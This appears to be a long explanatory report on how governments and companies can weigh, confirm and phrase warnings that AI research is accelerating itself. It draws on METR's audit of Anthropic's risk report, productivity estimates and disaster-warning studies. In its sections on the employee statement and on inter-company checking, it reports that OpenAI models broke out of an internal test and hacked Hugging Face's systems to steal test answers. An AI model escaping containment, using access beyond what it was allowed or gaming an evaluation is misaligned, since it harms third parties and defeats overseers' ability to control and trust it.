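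The case against believing companies usually starts with their motives. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Some of the more sceptical ones pointed out that companies answer to investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. Critics of the technology industry, quoted in the blog post *Experts don't trust tech CEOs on AI, survey shows*, argue that companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support regulation because smaller challengers would find it harder to comply.

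How a company reports a figure is better evidence of whether to trust it than a motive to exaggerate, which does not show that any particular figure is wrong. In a critique of Anthropic's claim that its staff had become four times as productive, Redwood Research complained that the company had published almost nothing about how it ran the survey, and had not made clear what it meant by productivity or how confident it was in the number. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had also rewritten two of its risk thresholds by August 2026. One had covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make novel weapons, and now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. When a company changes a threshold, readers cannot tell whether the danger has changed just from the company's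 verdict on whether its AI meets that threshold.

However, Anthropic published many of the reasons for doubting its June figures alongside the figures, which is what Lindell and Perry mean by willingness to tell the whole story. Companies can also gain from sounding calm, because reporting a low risk can let them continue their work without new restrictions. Their reassurances therefore need as much checking as their warnings.

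### An audit of a reassurance

The most detailed public check of this kind concerns Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). In one part of the report, Anthropic assessed whether its models could automate research so well that they caused a catastrophe, for instance by speeding up AI development beyond anyone's control or by giving one group far more power than others. It concluded that the risk was very low because Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was not close to doing all the work of its researchers.

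Anthropic's automated tests could no longer rule out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. On one set of research tasks the model scored at or near the maximum on most items. On another it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had decided beforehand that only a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence. The judgement therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether, within three months and with better supporting software, the model could replace an entry-level researcher, and counted a probability above 50% as a yes. It reported that none of the 16 thought the model met this threshold. Staff said the model could not manage week-long, ambiguous tasks by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

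METR examined this argument with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems with the survey.

The survey's lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. A researcher who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 49%, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low even if everyone answered honestly and accurately. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

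Five of the 16 had initially given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five directly and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on them, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Employees may also find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form. Because Anthropic followed up only on the answers that implied more risk, it could not catch mistakes in the reassuring ones.

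One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted this person among those who thought the model fell short. The accurate result was fifteen people below 50% after follow-up and one missing answer. METR (2026) treated this as a significant problem in its original review but dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

The survey's wording may also have influenced people. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the company's main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the key question came under a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.

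METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate AI research. The argument covered full recursive self-improvement but not self-accelerating research. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all of the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied largely on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of research. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. An official who asked only whether METR agreed with Anthropic would have correctly noted "yes" but missed the finding that Anthropic had not proved its case.

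The audit's slowness limits its use as a template for checking a takeoff warning. METR started on March 6 and published on May 8, nine weeks later. Its conclusion covers Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but Anthropic was already polling staff about the stronger Mythos Preview in March. By the time officials could read the review, it no longer covered the company's best model.

Anthropic also had the right to veto publication in the pilot. It did not use the veto or remove anything. It also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details and nothing more. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered several companies and gave them no right of approval, but METR still describes that pilot as "not designed to provide robust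 accountability".

Outside review has not become routine either. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an external review of these reports. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026), a commentary, says the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 edition. It adds that the company conceded objections to its argument at several points but left its conclusions unchanged.

### From a faster researcher to faster progress

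METR criticised the February survey for framing that could make a model look less capable. The critics of Anthropic's later productivity figure worry about the opposite error, that staff overstate how much AI helps. The two cases look more like weak measurement than a consistent effort to exaggerate.

Part of the problem is that "four times as productive" can mean several things. Redwood Research prefers a strict definition, under which the company would be equally happy keeping AI or giving it up and having the same staff work four times as fast on everything, including meetings and thinking. A looser definition compares how long last week's work took with how long it would have taken without AI. This usually gives a higher number, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

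Even on the strict definition, a fourfold speed-up does not make AI progress four times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI does not supply more of that. Redwood's estimate uses a simple formula:

R = L^0.55 × C^0.45

R is the speed-up in research progress, L is the speed-up in researchers' work, and C is the increase in computing power for experiments. If L is 4 and C stays at 1, R is about 2.15. Redwood then assumes that research produces about two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs produce the rest. The speed-up in overall progress is therefore two thirds of 2.15 plus one third, or about 1.75.

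Redwood guesses, with low confidence, that the staff were about 1.55 times as fast, and it does not believe the fourfold figure. Kwa, the METR researcher who wrote the July note on Anthropic's code, started from the eightfold rise in code per engineer and reached a figure in between. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, their total output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.83. The last column for Kwa and the last two for Redwood's guess come from applying Redwood's formula to their figures.

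| Starting point | Speed-up of researchers | Speed-up of research progress | Speed-up of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff poll, taken literally | 4 | 2.15 | 1.75 |
| Kwa's calculation from lines of code | 2.83 | 1.77 | about 1.5 |
| Redwood's own guess | 1.55 | about 1.3 | about 1.2 |

The three entries in the last column range from a modest acceleration to a large one, and all are below Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of overall progress. An official who read only the first column might instead think the sources disagreed about whether a takeoff had begun.

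The formula is itself a guess. Redwood considers it somewhat plausible that the exponent on researchers' work is as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7. With those exponents, a fourfold speed-up would multiply overall progress by about 1.3 or 2.1. Kwa's figure also depends on new code being worth as much as old code. If AI code is 1.83 times as long as human code for the same job, the rough central estimate from an earlier METR experiment, researchers' output is only about 1.8 to 2.1 times what it was. Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's analysis.

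Asking staff is easy but unreliable. In METR's early 2025 experiment, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. A year later METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question's wording. METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have learned caution from the earlier experiment, or become too cautious. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not be typical. METR advises companies to define the question carefully and to ask managers or productivity researchers, who may give less biased answers than the people doing the work.

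Controlled experiments have become less reliable too. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were refusing to do half their tasks without AI, even for $50 an hour, and that 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks they did not want to do without it. The experiment therefore missed the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, and METR thinks its result likely underestimates the benefit of AI. If a recipient compares a company's survey with an independent experiment, the survey's figure may be too high and the experiment's too low.

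### Why informed people disagree

Sources with the same evidence can also draw different conclusions. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven current employees of leading AI companies, four former employees and nine academics. Company researchers mostly expected a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome.

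Company researchers said they discussed recursive self-improvement regularly and that their leaders encouraged it. Some academics said the subject could damage a career, and one mentioned the risk of being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Academics can therefore face pressure even when they are independent of the companies, and their silence about a takeoff is weak evidence that there is nothing to worry about.

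The interviews suggest several explanations for the divide. Company researchers have closely watched AI improve and have seen earlier objections fail. People who already believed in rapid progress may have been more likely to join the companies. Company staff may also benefit from optimism, as academics may from scepticism. An outsider should move towards the companies' view if the first explanation is right, but has much less reason to if the divide comes from selection or incentives. The interviews are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

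The disagreement was also narrower than "divide" implies. Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But the sample was not random, and 157 of the 182 researchers invited did not take part. The interviews were also done before companies released most of their 2026 figures, and those figures may have changed some researchers' minds.

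A small forecasting study tested which evidence would bring people's forecasts closer together. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported predictions from eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting ("experts") and ten "superforecasters", who have outstanding records at predicting world events but do not specialise in AI. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked them how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029, meaning a two-year period with as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

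The forecasters then considered hypothetical test results. If AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the two groups' medians were 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement disappeared. Neither group thought it would learn much from AI beating people on day-long tasks, because many forecasters expected that anyway. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters considered a tripling more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. At least for these superforecasters, a demanding test would be more convincing than a panel of experts.

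No result led the experts and superforecasters to agree about the consequences. METR asked about extreme events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, or global energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median estimates were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that progress had become three or ten times faster, partly because the superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes. The study had only 18 participants, so its findings are tentative, but they suggest that advisers could agree that AI research is accelerating and still give officials opposite advice about whether anyone needs protection.

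### Whom the public trusts

Officials may also have to justify their response to the public, which tends to distrust many of the likely sources. In a 2023 poll of American voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll*. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports that thousands of Americans surveyed between 2023 and 2025 trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general. Governments are not necessarily trusted more. In a November 2025 survey of 1,501 American adults, only 31% trusted information from the US government, while 37% trusted AI searches, according to Government Technology's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?*

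People might accept a warning even from a source they don't trust much. The main reason for distrusting AI scientists was concern that their research has dangerous unintended consequences, and someone with that concern might readily believe an AI scientist who confirmed it. Likewise, someone who doesn't trust executives to write the rules could still believe them when they say that their own product is dangerous.

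A direct test would attribute the same warning to different sources and compare people's responses, which these polls did not do. The message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) comes closer, but it compared topics rather than sources. Among 1,063 respondents, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about human extinction had the least. Nobody can yet say with much confidence whether the public would be more likely to believe a takeoff warning from a company, an evaluator or a government.

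### A checklist for weighing a source

An official or a safety lead can put these questions to anyone who sends a takeoff warning, or who says that there is no need for one:

- What did you measure yourself, and what are you repeating from someone else?
- Have you seen the latest internal results, and do you understand what they imply for the pace of research?
- What would you gain if people believed you, and what would it cost you?
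- What were the exact questions, how many people answered, and what happened to missing or changed answers?
- Does your figure describe one person's output, research progress or AI progress as a whole?
- Which evidence counts against your conclusion?
- Who decided what you could see, and could anyone have stopped you from publishing?
- If you are right, whose job is it to act?

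## Checking a warning with others

After putting these questions to one source, an official will usually turn to someone else. He might call a colleague in another department, ask an adviser who knows the field, or find out what other governments are doing. This is called milling, and the part that tests whether the warning is true is called warning confirmation.

### Why people mill

Most situations have an agreed response, such as stopping at a red light. Emergent norm theory, which the sociologists Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian set out in the 1950s, describes what people do when there isn't one. They do not know what is going on or what others would consider sensible, so they talk, watch one another and try out explanations. Gradually one explanation gains more support than the rest, along with a view of what people ought to do. The group then treats that view as a norm, even though it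 formed only recently.

On the street by the river, one neighbour might say that the water always stops at the lower field, and another that the gates on the upstream dam are open. Someone starts loading a car. After twenty minutes the neighbours have more or less decided to leave, and a household that would have stayed now finds it awkward to stay. If the second neighbour had been at work that day, the others might have decided to stay. The theory explains why people mill, but it does not imply that they reach the right answer.

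It also implies that people mill more when a situation is less familiar. Office staff who practise a fire drill every few months have a norm for responding to the alarm. No government has responded to a confirmed takeoff warning, and officials have no shared idea of what a sensible response would be. If the theory holds for them, they will mill a great deal.

Dynes and Quarantelli (1973), in *The Family and Community Context of Individual Reactions to Disaster*, reached a similar conclusion from field studies. In the disasters they reviewed, people generally heard warnings with or through others, judged them by how people they knew reacted, and tended to leave or stay as others did. They criticised the assumption that officials send a message and each person responds to its content.

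### What people did after real warnings

A flood in Denver, Colorado, on June 16, 1965, forced about 3,700 families out of their homes. *Families in Disaster* (Drabek and Boggs, 1968) draws on interviews with a random sample of 278 of those families. Their usual first reaction to a warning was marked disbelief, no matter who gave it.

Dynes and Quarantelli give further figures from Drabek's flood research. Radio or television gave 52% of the families their first warning, and two thirds of those families heard it with other family members present. For 26%, the first sign of danger came from friends, neighbours or relatives. People then checked with these same groups, mostly face to face with neighbours and by telephone with friends and relatives. Only 9% of households tried to check with officials.

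The sample included only families who left, so we cannot tell from it how many others checked, felt reassured and stayed. The disbelief also suggests that source credibility has limits. A trusted source may have little effect on people's first reaction and more on what they conclude once they start checking, though the Denver interviews do not establish this.

If officials behave like the Denver families, they will check a takeoff warning first with people they already know, such as a former colleague or the adviser down the corridor. Few of those people will have seen any company's internal data. Organisations also confirm warnings. *Get to high ground!* (Worth and McLuckie, 1977) compared when agencies and residents in ten Colorado communities received and confirmed warnings during the same month's floods, and found that some towns did much better than others.

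Studies of the September 11, 2001 attack on the World Trade Center add evidence about how people's views change while they gather information. According to the review *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, several independent studies found that people who felt at greater risk were more likely to decide to evacuate and responded faster, while people who felt little risk delayed. Kuligowski interviewed evacuees and used the PADM to model their decisions. Some people felt at risk as soon as they noticed the impact and decided early to leave. Others received weaker or later cues and felt at risk only later.

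Some people who quickly felt at risk became less worried as weaker cues followed, so further information can lead people to abandon a correct first impression. Similarly, a safety lead who was alarmed one quarter might become less worried after ordinary benchmark results the next. The exact order of the survivors' thoughts is uncertain because they recalled them in interviews afterwards.

The third case was a false warning. At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii carried an alert telling people to shelter from an incoming ballistic missile. An employee of the state's emergency management agency had mistaken a drill for a real attack and sent the alert. The agency took 38 minutes to retract it.

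Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019), in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, studied original Twitter posts about Hawaii's false missile alert of January 2018. They examined 5,880 posts from the 38 minutes before the alert was corrected and 8,650 from the next 38 minutes. In the first period, they found four themes: people tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on, expressed fear, and tried to authenticate it, for instance by asking why there was nothing on the news. Some people therefore tried to check the alert even when they thought a missile was on its way. The study does not give the share who did, and people who post on Twitter during an emergency may not be typical.

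### What checking is good for

In Hawaii, the people who doubted the alert were right. Several public authorities posted on Twitter at the time that it was a false alarm, so people who kept looking could find out. The agency, however, let one employee send a missile alert without a second person logging in to approve it. A colleague who had understood that it was a drill might have stopped the message.

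A takeoff warning could be wrong for ordinary reasons, such as leaked test questions or extra computing power. The measured effect can also shrink when it is rechecked, as it did when METR added other developers' models to its calculation of Anthropic's benchmark speed-up.

People who confer may also benefit from combining what they know. *Disentangling the Impact of Social Groups on Response Times and Movement Dynamics* describes both this benefit and the delays that groups can face in evacuations. Members of a group may lose time finding each other after an alarm and then agreeing on a direction. But if two of them have each noticed a different exit, they can compare the exits and choose the faster route.

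Successfully confirming a warning can make people more likely to comply with it but also make them start later. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the lead time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 100 families would leave at once if they had no way to check, and 80 would leave after checking for an hour and a half. Packing and driving take another hour. With three hours of lead time, checking gets 80 families out instead of 50. With two hours, it gets none out, although 50 would have escaped by leaving at once. A fuller message may answer some questions in advance, and researchers have tested this idea in experiments on message length.

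### The smoke-filled room

People can also check a warning just by watching how others behave. A 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley shows how badly this can mislead them. Students filled in questionnaires in a room while what looked like smoke came in through a vent. Some students were alone, some sat with two actors told to appear unconcerned, and the rest were in groups of three real participants, none of whom knew what was happening.

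| Who was in the room | How often somebody reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of students |
| One student with two unconcerned actors | 10% of students |
| Three real participants | 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

The most surprising result is that groups of three were less likely to report the smoke than one student alone, even though no actor was misleading them. If each member had been as likely to report it as a student alone, the chance of all three failing to do so would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2%, and at least one person should have reported it in 98% of groups.

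Researchers explain this in two ways. Perhaps the students were worried but did not want to look frightened, so each hid the worry and believed the others' apparent calm was real. Or perhaps they saw that nobody was reacting and concluded that the smoke was harmless. Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, notes that Latané and Darley leaned towards the second explanation, and that students who stayed reportedly said, correctly, that it probably wasn't smoke. Under either explanation, the group would have done better if someone had asked each student privately what they thought.

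The experiment was small, and students in a laboratory may expect someone else to be in charge. But officials and companies may face a similar problem. An official who sees no other government reacting to a company's figures may be reassured, even though those governments are also watching to see whether his reacts.

### Whether AI needs a fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied the experiment to AI in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Yudkowsky argued that people do not act on ambiguous danger because they fear looking panicky. A fire alarm, which he considered weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, still helps because it creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows there is an alarm, everyone knows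 that everyone else knows, and so on. People can then leave without embarrassment.

Yudkowsky then argued that no development in AI will do the same for AGI before it arrives. By his argument, people who say they will act once the danger becomes clear are waiting for a signal that will never come, and they should decide now, while they are still uncertain.

Grace tentatively accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to react, but disputes the account of fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed where they were even though a fire alarm also rang. In another experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. She suggests an alarm may help mainly by giving people an objective reason they can defend afterwards. A friend who says "this is smoke, we have to get out" can also give them one.

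Grace's larger objection is that people usually escape danger gradually, rather than through a single moment of common knowledge. Evidence accumulates, discussion grows, and a few people accept the embarrassment of speaking up early, which makes it easier for others to follow. Each person can choose when to act. She admits that this process is not obviously adequate for AI, and recommends that people correct for their bias towards calm.

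Other evidence supports Grace's account of how alarms work. *Evacuation behaviors and emergency communications* describes an unannounced drill at an underground station. Evacuation took up to nine minutes with an alarm alone, but between one and seven minutes when passengers also got voice announcements, directions from staff or information on displays. Yudkowsky emphasised that an alarm alerts everyone at once to a possible problem, but many people still seem to need someone to explain what is happening and what to do.

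The smoke experiment supports Yudkowsky's underlying point that people in danger together can reassure one another by doing nothing. His forecast about AI has so far held up only in part. By the summer of 2026, no single event had settled the question for everybody, but people's views had changed. Many of those closest to the research had begun to voice their concern in public, which looks more like Grace's gradual escalation.

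### A statement from more than a thousand employees

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 people signed it within about a day. Signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and senior figures at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

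The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that the world would need to "deliberately pace" automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

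Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count of signatures from the first evening. Based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. A little under half of all signatures came from Anthropic, and SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing.

In disaster researchers' terms, the statement is a large social cue. Before July, a researcher at Google might have worried about self-accelerating research without knowing how many people at rival companies shared the worry. Afterwards she could see their names on the statement, and she knew they could see hers. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that the industry may need ways to coordinate. The statement may also have made the subject less embarrassing for officials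 to raise, since a civil servant who mentions an intelligence explosion in a meeting can now point to the chief scientists who signed.

But the statement contains no measurements. The signatories wrote that companies "believe they could be close" to automating AI research and that it is hard to predict how much progress would speed up. Someone could agree with every word and still think no takeoff was under way. The 96% of staff who had not signed on the first evening provide little evidence against a takeoff, since many may not have seen the statement or may not have wanted to put their names to it.

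The signatures were not independent judgements either. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's endorsement is therefore not evidence that a separate reader examined the text and was persuaded. Many signatories had probably also read the same figures from Anthropic in June, and they signed a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies.

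It is also unclear exactly what they agreed on. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Zvi quotes, complained that "emerging risks" could mean models that break out of a test environment or machines that replace humanity. Zvi thinks the wording was deliberately ambiguous so that people with different views could sign, and he defends it for that reason. The statement therefore made a shared concern commonly known but left open how large the danger is.

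Critics mostly questioned whether the request was sincere or workable. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes three objections: China might not wait, the companies could stop on their own if they were worried, and rules that slow everyone may protect the firms already ahead. These objections bear on what governments should do, but none is evidence about how fast AI research is moving.

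### How much three reports are worth

An official who hears the same warning three times has to decide how much the second and third add. Suppose he initially thinks there is a 10% chance that AI research is accelerating itself. He then receives a report that it is, which he thinks is four times as likely if the acceleration is real as if it isn't. For example, the test behind the report might detect real acceleration 80% of the time and give a false alarm 20% of the time when there is none.

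The calculation is easiest with odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and each independent report multiplies the first number by 4. The first report makes the odds 4 to 9, which is a probability of about 31% (4 divided by 13). A second makes them 16 to 9, or 64%, and a third makes them 64 to 9, or about 88%.

Now suppose a company publishes one figure, an adviser quotes it in a briefing, and a newspaper prints it. The official again has three reports, but the second and third would have appeared whether or not the figure was right, so they add no evidence. His confidence should stay at 31%. If he counts all three as separate evidence, he will be almost three times as confident as he should be.

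| What the official hears | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One report | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Two independent reports | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Three independent reports | 64 to 9 | 88% |
| Three reports that repeat one figure | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Two independent reports, and a third independent test that finds no acceleration | 4 to 9 | 31% |

In practice he will often be unsure whether the reports are independent, and even a small doubt matters. With the 80% and 20% figures above, a one-in-ten chance that all three reports repeat a single test result lowers the probability of acceleration from 88% to 69%, and an even chance lowers it to 41%. The drop is steep because, if there is no acceleration, three independent tests would all give a false alarm less than 1% of the time, while a single test would give one 20% of the time.

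The result also depends on the official's initial estimate. An official who began at 1% would reach only about 39% after three independent reports, and about 4% after three copies of the same report. Reports based on separate data may not be independent either, because two evaluators who use the same flawed benchmark can make the same mistake.

Readers can easily miss that two news stories repeat the same report. In September 2026, a Netscape news page carried *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), and Fortune carried *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Both were versions of one Associated Press report by the same journalist, with small differences in what the editors kept.

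### What stops companies from checking with each other

The best independent evidence about one company's acceleration would often come from another company. If a second developer saw the same change in its own research, the first developer's finding would be much less likely to be a measurement error.

When companies hold different parts of the evidence, it can take days to work out what happened. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

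Competition makes such exchanges hard. A company that tells a rival how fast its research is speeding up also reveals how far ahead it is, and perhaps how it got there. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting much of METR's evidence. A company might also worry that a rival would answer dishonestly or use the warning to catch up. Axios describes the wider situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies may be safer if they slow down together, but any company that slows down alone risks losing. Sharing measurements is a partly similar problem, since each company would like to see the others' figures without showing its own.

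Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, is a further difficulty. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, all within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the four companies in a federal court in California on behalf of subscribers across the country. According to Huamani, they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable.

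The plaintiffs object to an agreement to restrain progress, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. Two safety teams comparing measurements is different from such an agreement. But the plaintiffs also cite *Pacing the Frontier* as an early stage of the coordination. If a public request to the government can become evidence in a lawsuit, a cautious company lawyer may well advise a safety lead not to call her counterpart at a rival to ask whether its research is speeding up too. That could happen even if the suit fails.

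The companies disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Evan Miller, a lawyer, takes a view closer to Altman's and argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill that would help keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks.

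Antitrust exemptions have little support in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

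Guidance from antitrust agencies is a less ambitious remedy with more support. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether competing companies need special protection to coordinate on safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. Several mentioned existing procedures that let a company describe a plan to the Department of Justice or the FTC and ask for its view in advance. One expert who opposed an exemption acknowledged that fear of legal risk could discourage useful cooperation. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

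The experts were asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. Exchanging a few figures about the pace of research is a smaller request, and companies could reduce it further by sending the figures to an evaluator or a government institute that tells them only whether the others see the same change. Either arrangement would still carry some legal risk, but would give the agencies something specific to assess.

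### Rules for checking a takeoff warning

Officials and developers should name the people who will confirm a warning before one arrives. The Denver families turned to people they knew, and officials in a hurry will probably do the same, so they should get to know an evaluator, a technical expert at a government institute and a safety lead at a second developer beforehand. These contacts also need access to data and permission to share what they find. METR's reviews of Anthropic took nine and eleven weeks, and an official who starts negotiating access after the warning will wait longer than that. Companies should also ask the antitrust agencies beforehand what they may exchange.

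The official should check the warning with people who have separate data. A good group might include a second developer that has run its own internal tests, an evaluator that has done its own tests of released models, and someone who can estimate how much computing power the company has added. The official should collect each answer before any of them learns what the others think, because the students in the smoke-filled room went wrong by looking at each other first.

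An official checking a warning should set a time limit. The family by the river knows it has two hours for questions. With AI the lead time is unknown, so any limit is a judgement, but an official who allows fourteen days at least knows when checking has become waiting. Before he starts, he should write down which step he will take at each level of probability when the limit expires. If only two of his three confirmers have replied by then, he should act on those two replies and treat the third as missing, not as a sign that all is well.

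## Making a warning specific enough to act on

An official who allows fourteen days for checking may spend several of them working out what the warning means. The sender can save that time by answering the official's likely questions in the message. Disaster researchers use the term "specificity" for how exactly a warning states the threat, who it affects, when, and what to do.

### What a warning should contain

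Sutton (2025) told a congressional committee in *Effective Alerts and Warnings* that every warning needs the same five elements, whatever the hazard. The table's last column is an inference about how they apply to AI.

| Element | Flood | AI takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The county sheriff | The developer, with a named person who can answer questions |
| Threat and consequences | The river is rising fast and will soon be deep enough to sweep away cars | Which measure of AI research has changed, by how much, and what harm could follow |
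| Who is affected | Everyone on Mill Lane below the church | For example, other developers or the operators of the power grid |
| Timing | Water will cut the road at five, so leave by four | When the next threshold is likely, and when the recipient must act |
| What to do | Drive to the school on the hill | A step that the recipient has the power to take |

A warning's timing includes both when the threat will arrive and when people must act. For years, alerts to American mobile phones gave only the time the alert expired, which confused people in focus groups.

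Only 8.5% of the alerts that American authorities sent to phones between 2012 and 2022 had all five elements on the list, according to Sutton. The original limit of 90 characters is only part of the reason. Even among alerts that could run to 360 characters, only 21.1% were complete, compared with 2.9% of 90-character alerts, according to a presentation by Olson for the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

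### What happens when something is missing

The most detailed experiments come from a project for the US Department of Homeland Security. For *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices*, Bean, Liu and colleagues (2014) showed 468 people a long message about a radiation emergency. Some saw all five elements, and the rest saw a version with one left out. The researchers counted how many people in each group scored above the overall median.

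Among people who saw the message without instructions, 17% scored above the median on understanding how to protect themselves, compared with 52% of those who saw the full message. They were also more likely to strongly intend to look for more information before acting (66% compared with 46%). When the message left out the description of the threat, fewer people understood the risk (33% compared with 55%) or felt personally at risk (33% compared with 50%).

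Leaving out the source, location or time did no clear harm in that experiment, but dropping them would be unwise. In *Content Mapping*, Sutton, Walpole and colleagues removed each element in turn from warnings about a wildfire and a chemical release, and found that the effect of removing an element depended on the hazard. Nobody has run such an experiment for AI, so a sender cannot know which element an official would need most.

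Bean and colleagues also tested length, with 155 people in a laboratory. The table shows the share who scored above the median.

| Message | Understood and believed it | Felt personally at risk | Likely to search before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 characters, standard order | 33% | 38% | 54% |
| 90 characters, improved order | 44% | 59% | 52% |
| 140 characters | 43% | 37% | 54% |
| 1,380 characters | 80% | 66% | 29% |

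With about 40 people per message, small differences mean little, but the longest message has a large advantage. It has room for instructions and the reasons for them, and 1,380 characters is still only about 230 words.

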